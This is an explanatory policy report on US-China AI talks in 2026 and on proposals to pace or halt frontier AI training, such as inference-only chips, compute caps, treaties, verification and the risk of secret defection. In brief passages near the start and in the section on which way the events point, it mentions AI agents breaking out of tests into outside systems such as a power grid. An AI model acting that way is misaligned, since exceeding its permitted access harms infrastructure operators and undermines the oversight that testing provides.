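At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Judging by that summer's incidents, the channel might be useful. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

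The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA reported just before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The seven-week delay is not alarming by itself, because the nuclear hotline took about ten weeks to go from agreement to operation in 1963. But an AI channel needs some agreement on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, while the hotline's designers did not have to decide what leaders would use it for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

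After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the main AI result that US officials announced. Bessent also said the agreement covered "major" military operations, which could leave out a drone attacking a single vehicle. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

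Neither agreement slows AI development. When Trump announced the incident channel, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and should stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence also makes Trump more willing to hold safety talks. If so, the belief that America is ahead makes it easier to agree on measures that reduce risk but harder to agree on a limit, and a closer race might reverse both effects.

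### Which way the events point

The shelved release is the best evidence in favor of interim rules. OpenAI found a problem in testing before the public had the model, and gave up a planned product because of it. Its August restriction on internal work is also encouraging, because the company tied it to a threshold it had published in advance. But these are two decisions by one company, both made within weeks of a very public embarrassment.

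Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is strong evidence against relying on voluntary conditional pauses. Anthropic had done the most to promote the idea and had the highest-scoring framework, but it concluded that it could not promise to stop alone. The break-ins are evidence against the early-2026 frameworks, because they happened during the testing that was supposed to make models safe. The break-ins are weaker evidence against safety rules in general, because developers can isolate their tests better and the next versions of the frameworks will very likely address the problem.

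Supporters of interim rules can say that companies paused when they saw danger, without any law requiring it. Critics can reply that the companies paused only briefly, after the damage, and judged for themselves when to resume. How OpenAI ends its September pause could help to decide between these views. If it publishes what it fixed and lets outsiders test the result before it restarts, the supporters' view becomes much more plausible. The critics will have the better case if OpenAI restarts soon after a competitor releases a stronger model and says little about the safeguards.

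It is also hard to tell whether interim rules have delayed a limit on AI. The accord probably did not change Trump's mind, since he ruled out slowing development three days before he signed it. It could still look like a substitute for a stronger measure, because it came 17 days after Amodei publicly called for slower development. The accord could have a larger effect on Congress, because legislators who might otherwise have written a law now have a list of deadlines to wait for, the last of which is at the end of January.

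## AI: proposals to pace, pause or prohibit frontier development

The White House Accord does not limit how large a model companies can train or how quickly they can train it. People who think frontier development itself is too fast or too dangerous have proposed limits on its pace, on training new models, on creating superintelligence, or on building data centers.

### Pace

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among 1,324 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research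 themselves. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so the statement has no trigger, duration or penalty.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also come to think developers might have to pace themselves so that society could adjust to new capabilities. Anthropic had proposed a month earlier that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training under strict conditions, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

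Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and none of the three is a moratorium. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he went no further because he thought democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and he called the higher forms of global agreement "unlikely". His November proposals were more definite because they included a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a limit that a regulator could enforce.

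Other proposals would set thresholds now and slow development only if they are crossed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

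The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes an emergency power to shut down AI systems. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, a single Commerce Department official would control enforcement, and the states would permanently lose the power to act. If that official took no interest, nobody else could enforce the law.

### Training

Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would restart after analyzing the danger and putting precautions in place. This extends a safety framework's conditional pause to competitors. That addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping its own pledge, but someone would still have to hold competitors to the pause.

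*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out four options. The first is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. The pause would end once the government had rules under which training could resume.

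Semafor describes the group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China to let the industry prepare for safe development. Under the plan, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

The October 2026 working paper behind Fithian and Holliday's ten-year stop proposes the most detailed mechanism, which its more than two dozen authors call a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch to making inference-only chips, which restrict certain operations that training needs and inference doesn't, so neither people nor an AI system trying to improve itself could use them efficiently for training. Manufacturers could also build the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards.

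In the most restrictive version, manufacturers build one approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas. The HC1 can run only one small model from Meta. Taalas claims it is much faster than rival chips, but nobody had published independent tests.

The HC1 is also far from being able to run a frontier model. It stores a model of eight billion weights at four bits each, or about 4 gigabytes. The largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running one would take roughly 250 such chips at the same density. Companies have had little reason to solve this problem, because a chip that holds one model is worthless when a better model appears. Fithian, Holliday and an economist colleague argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips worth producing. DuPont set a precedent by developing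 replacements for CFCs once it expected a limit on them.

While factories switched over, governments would have to register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was training with them, and gradually retire them. Some could stay in use at internationally governed research sites for declared, transparent work.

The plan depends on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the parts. It judges that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. The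 same plants also make phone chips, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the two kinds differ enough for monitors to tell them apart.

According to the op-ed in Mint, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The op-ed names no safety test that would end the pause. The working paper also assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check on the other.

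### Superintelligence and data centers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to tell in advance whether a training run would produce superintelligence.

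A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids the second problem by limiting compute, which inspectors can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the compute limit easier to evade. The draft calls such a halt the only acceptable response to the danger of AI taking control from people.

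| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | How it ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | A much more capable model | After 60 to 90 days | National law |
| AI Futures Project's first option | Gains in frontier capability | The government's order | When rules for training are ready | All compute goes to inference |
| Plan A | Frontier development | AI matches top experts, in 2035 | Restart in 2040 | Chip counts and audited data centers |
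| Hardwired pause | Training of new frontier models | The US and China both agree | After about ten years | Replacement of training-capable chips |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | None; it would start at once | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | The treaty takes effect | When superintelligence would be safe | Monitored chips and international checks |

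The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would limit the computing power available for training. It would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. Inspectors could spot a half-built data center much more easily than a forbidden training run.

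But companies could keep training in the data centers they already have, and could move more of their chips from serving customers to research. The bill would also burden people who only want to use existing AI, because new data centers run models as well as train them. It therefore restricts more activity than the hardwired pause and gives less assurance that frontier training will stop.

### Checking compliance

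Limits on training are easier to verify than most limits on software because training takes so many chips for so long. Fithian estimates in Nautilus that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A country that cheated on this scale would have to hide a very large data center or pretend for months that the data center was serving customers. Businesses also declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct the cost, which leaves a record of where most chips went.

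Research is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could develop better methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in a permitted training run at a monitored one. Software could scan what people ask AI models to do and flag forbidden research, but a capable model can run on so few chips that the scanning would have to cover nearly every cluster.

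Human inspectors could start sooner than new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes whole-lab inspection, in which Americans and Chinese would enter each other's AI companies and read internal messages, code and computing records without being able to change anything. This could detect violations of specific rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do research unsupervised, but it would also show each government its rival's most valuable secrets. Some scholars think arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance also weakens security.

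Where to set a limit depends partly on how long a cheater would need to do something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted uranium enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time* applies this idea to AI and argues for a low threshold. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so a pause at 80% of the way to a dangerous capability would leave much less warning than a pause at 60%.

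### Preparation as an interim measure

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that reject a halt today will still be able to impose one if they later want one. The paper, which he wrote at MIRI, uses the institute's draft treaty as its model of a working halt and lists 15 developments that could make it fail.

Barnett proposes preventing dangerous models from being trained. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use would require monitoring far smaller groups of chips. And nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because training leaves copies on many chips.

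| What might go wrong | Example | How reversible Barnett thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Chips spread widely through sales and smuggling | Difficult to reverse |
| Compute limits stop working | Better methods cut the compute a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Dangerous models already exist | Someone trains one or releases its weights | Almost impossible to reverse |
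| Politics gets in the way | States refuse to let inspectors in | Reversible |

The paper rates three of its five political obstacles as reversible, compared with one of its ten technical ones. If these ratings are right, a government that waits for political agreement may get it after the technical means to carry it out have gone. Some of the technical obstacles are already emerging. Most AI chips are still in a few large data centers, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, and companies publish research on how to train one model across many separate sites.

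The ratings are Barnett's judgment rather than measurements, and he works for an institute that wants a halt. He acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. That reasoning could justify acting early against almost anything, so it is persuasive only if the early steps have few downsides.

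Barnett wants governments to locate existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment from spreading, fund research on monitoring, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. He would also have small customers rent computing power over the internet rather than buy chips. The United States and China could start by exchanging information about large data centers. Developers could keep training frontier models under all of these measures.

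Preparation is therefore an unusual interim measure. A hotline reduces danger from the day it opens, but a chip register does little until someone uses it to enforce a limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will want a halt, and preparation raises the chance that a halt would work from 30% to 60%. The overall chance of a working halt then rises from 6% to 12%. If preparation also reassured politicians so much that the chance of governments wanting a halt fell to 10%, the overall chance would be back at 6%.

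People who disagree about a halt can still support many of the same measures. Fist and colleagues doubt that pacing is worthwhile but recommend verification tools, company reporting and diplomacy with China, partly because an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with a crude ban on data centers. They also recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A longer lead could make an agreement harder to reach, since a country that is far behind has less reason to accept a freeze.

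### Secret defection

A government that stops training might find out too late that its rival has not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long that government would have before the rival caught up. In one example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up.

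This margin shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. After two years, a cheating follower would need less than six months. The other government would have to monitor more closely to catch it in time, which costs more. In the example, after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also made verified commitments to safety research, the agreement could last about 25 months. A rival with as much compute as the leader would be harder to deter because it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Gan assumed most of the inputs or took them from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the direction of each effect is more informative than the exact timing.

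Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of these figures. But Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, whereas the hardwired pause would stop production of the chips a cheater needs. That should lengthen these periods considerably. Fithian admits that the verification tools are unfinished, though he thinks the scale of the cheating would make up for some of their weaknesses.

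### Efficiency gains

A cap on compute becomes less useful as developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model would take a million chips today and inspectors could miss a secret cluster of 1,000, the cap would fail once efficiency had improved a thousandfold, because the secret cluster could then produce the model.

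| Efficiency gain each year | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 years |
| Threefold | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold | 3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 years |

On these assumptions, a ten-year pause works only if efficiency no more than doubles each year, which is slower than the lowest estimate. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a point at which it breaks down because the training run has become too small to police.

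Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a legal compute threshold can reach frontier performance by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. The hardwired pause deliberately allows this, although chip producers could restrict their chips to approved models.

Supporters can reply that efficiency would improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers usually test new methods by training models with them. Governments could also restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks they would have to in order to restrain AI for more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a state would have trouble recruiting many of them in secret. But the shortage of researchers would be much less of an obstacle if AI systems could do the research. A decade-long pause is therefore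 much more plausible if it starts before AI reaches that point, which the companies expect to happen within a few years.

### A jump when the halt ends

If chips pile up during a pause, developers will have far more of them when it ends. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a five-year pause, research would then restart at 32 times its old speed, and what used to take a year would take about eleven days. A reader of the research group AI Impacts suggested that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up during a pause that would speed up later work. Progress in AI may instead depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

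A government that foresaw such a jump might keep postponing the restart, which is one way a temporary halt could become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* discusses that outcome.

The hardwired pause would avoid most of this problem by not producing the chips. Governments could also raise a cap on compute gradually at the end of a pause instead of removing it at once. Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model by almost two-thirds. Under that assumption, five years of research would outweigh the extra speed, so a fast restart could be safe. But if researchers can learn to control advanced models only by studying them, they would learn much less during the pause, and the jump would be a serious danger.

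### Lost benefits

A halt delays any benefits the next models would bring. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's September essay, the speakers ask how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

About 60 million people die each year. If new models would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in roughly 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the halt would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That threshold rises to about 1.5 points if the models would have prevented 20% of deaths. Someone who counts future generations would accept a far smaller reduction. Two decades ago Bostrom argued on such grounds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point might justify delaying technology for over ten million years.

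The loss also depends on what the halt covers. Existing models would remain available under the hardwired pause, and companies have probably not yet found most of the uses for them. Some of the medical benefit may come from narrow systems that a limit on frontier training would not restrict.

### Concentration of power

A freeze could protect the companies that are already ahead. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, who says whoever has the strongest model when a freeze starts would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller American and Canadian companies quoted in the article have similar complaints. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, adds that firms shut out of a market either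 sell themselves to the leader or close.

This is a good objection to a freeze that keeps every company where it is. A ceiling on capability would instead let smaller companies keep developing until they reached it. The hardwired pause falls between the two, since a company without a frontier model could not train one but might be able to license one. Its supporters accept that the leading developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

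The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a more serious charge, that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Inspecting a few chip factories and a few hundred data centers hardly requires tyranny, and nuclear inspectors already do something similar. But the charge becomes stronger as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model needed only a handful of chips, governments could enforce a pause only by watching ordinary offices and homes. Supporters should probably say how much surveillance they would accept before abandoning a pause.

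### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result. Several executives have said they support slowing down, but that doesn't prove they agreed with each other to do it.

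The antitrust objection applies to private agreements between companies, not to a company that delays its own training run, as Anthropic did, or to companies that slow down because a statute requires it. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer Amodei's legal limits to OpenAI's plan for agreement among laboratories, unless Congress grants an exemption. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar distinction when he criticized a "privately coordinated slowdown".

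### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Free Beacon replies that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty, and that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop others from acquiring them. It points to South Korea, where most people now want their country to have its own bomb.

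The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to prove. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test, so their weapons are mainly evidence that a treaty does little to restrain states outside it. That would matter for AI if a country with many chips refused to sign a treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor model for most of these proposals, because an AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would leave American and Chinese companies free to train the most dangerous models. The treaties that limited the leading powers' own missiles are a closer match, and Barnett cites the inspections under the START agreements as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks despite deep distrust. However, those inspectors counted weapons that both sides already knew how to build and no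 longer wanted more of.

### Engineering evidence and political judgment

Nobody has tried to halt frontier AI, so the case for each proposal combines what engineers can measure with guesses about what governments will do.

The chip supply chain is known to be concentrated, and the number of chips in a frontier training run is a reasonable estimate. Engineers can test whether an inference-only chip resists training, but a prototype that runs one small model doesn't prove that factories could replace the world's AI hardware. The claim that a pause could last a decade rests partly on forecasts of efficiency, for which published estimates differ twentyfold. Monitoring tools have worked in demonstrations, but Barnett says they cannot yet withstand attacks by states.

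Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is a political judgment, as is any prediction about whether the US and Chinese governments would let inspectors in, punish a violation, or end a pause once it was safe to do so. He may well be right about the present governments, but the supply chain offers little evidence for his claim.

The US government has so far rejected proposals to slow frontier development. WKAR calls President Trump the loudest voice against a slowdown, and ChinaTalk's hosts say he called Amodei's appeal a conspiracy. Free Beacon notes that he began limiting the release of some models over the summer, but such limits still let companies train models.

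Gan's model partly supports that refusal if China keeps going. If the follower races, some domestic rules that make the leader's AI safer increase the risk to the world, because the follower catches up at a point when both have very capable systems. In the same model, both countries gain if they stop together and can check on each other. Neither has agreed to that, and Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such checks today.

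Spending on computing power adds to the resistance. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Investors who have paid for that much computing power are unlikely to welcome a law that stops companies from using it for training.

Holliday thinks political will is probably the hardest part of the plan, but says it could change within months if AI-driven attacks crippled important infrastructure. A government that changed its mind in a crisis would have to rely on whatever monitoring was ready by then. A small trial in which American and Chinese inspectors each monitored one of the other country's data centers could test the tools beforehand and reveal how much each side was willing to show.
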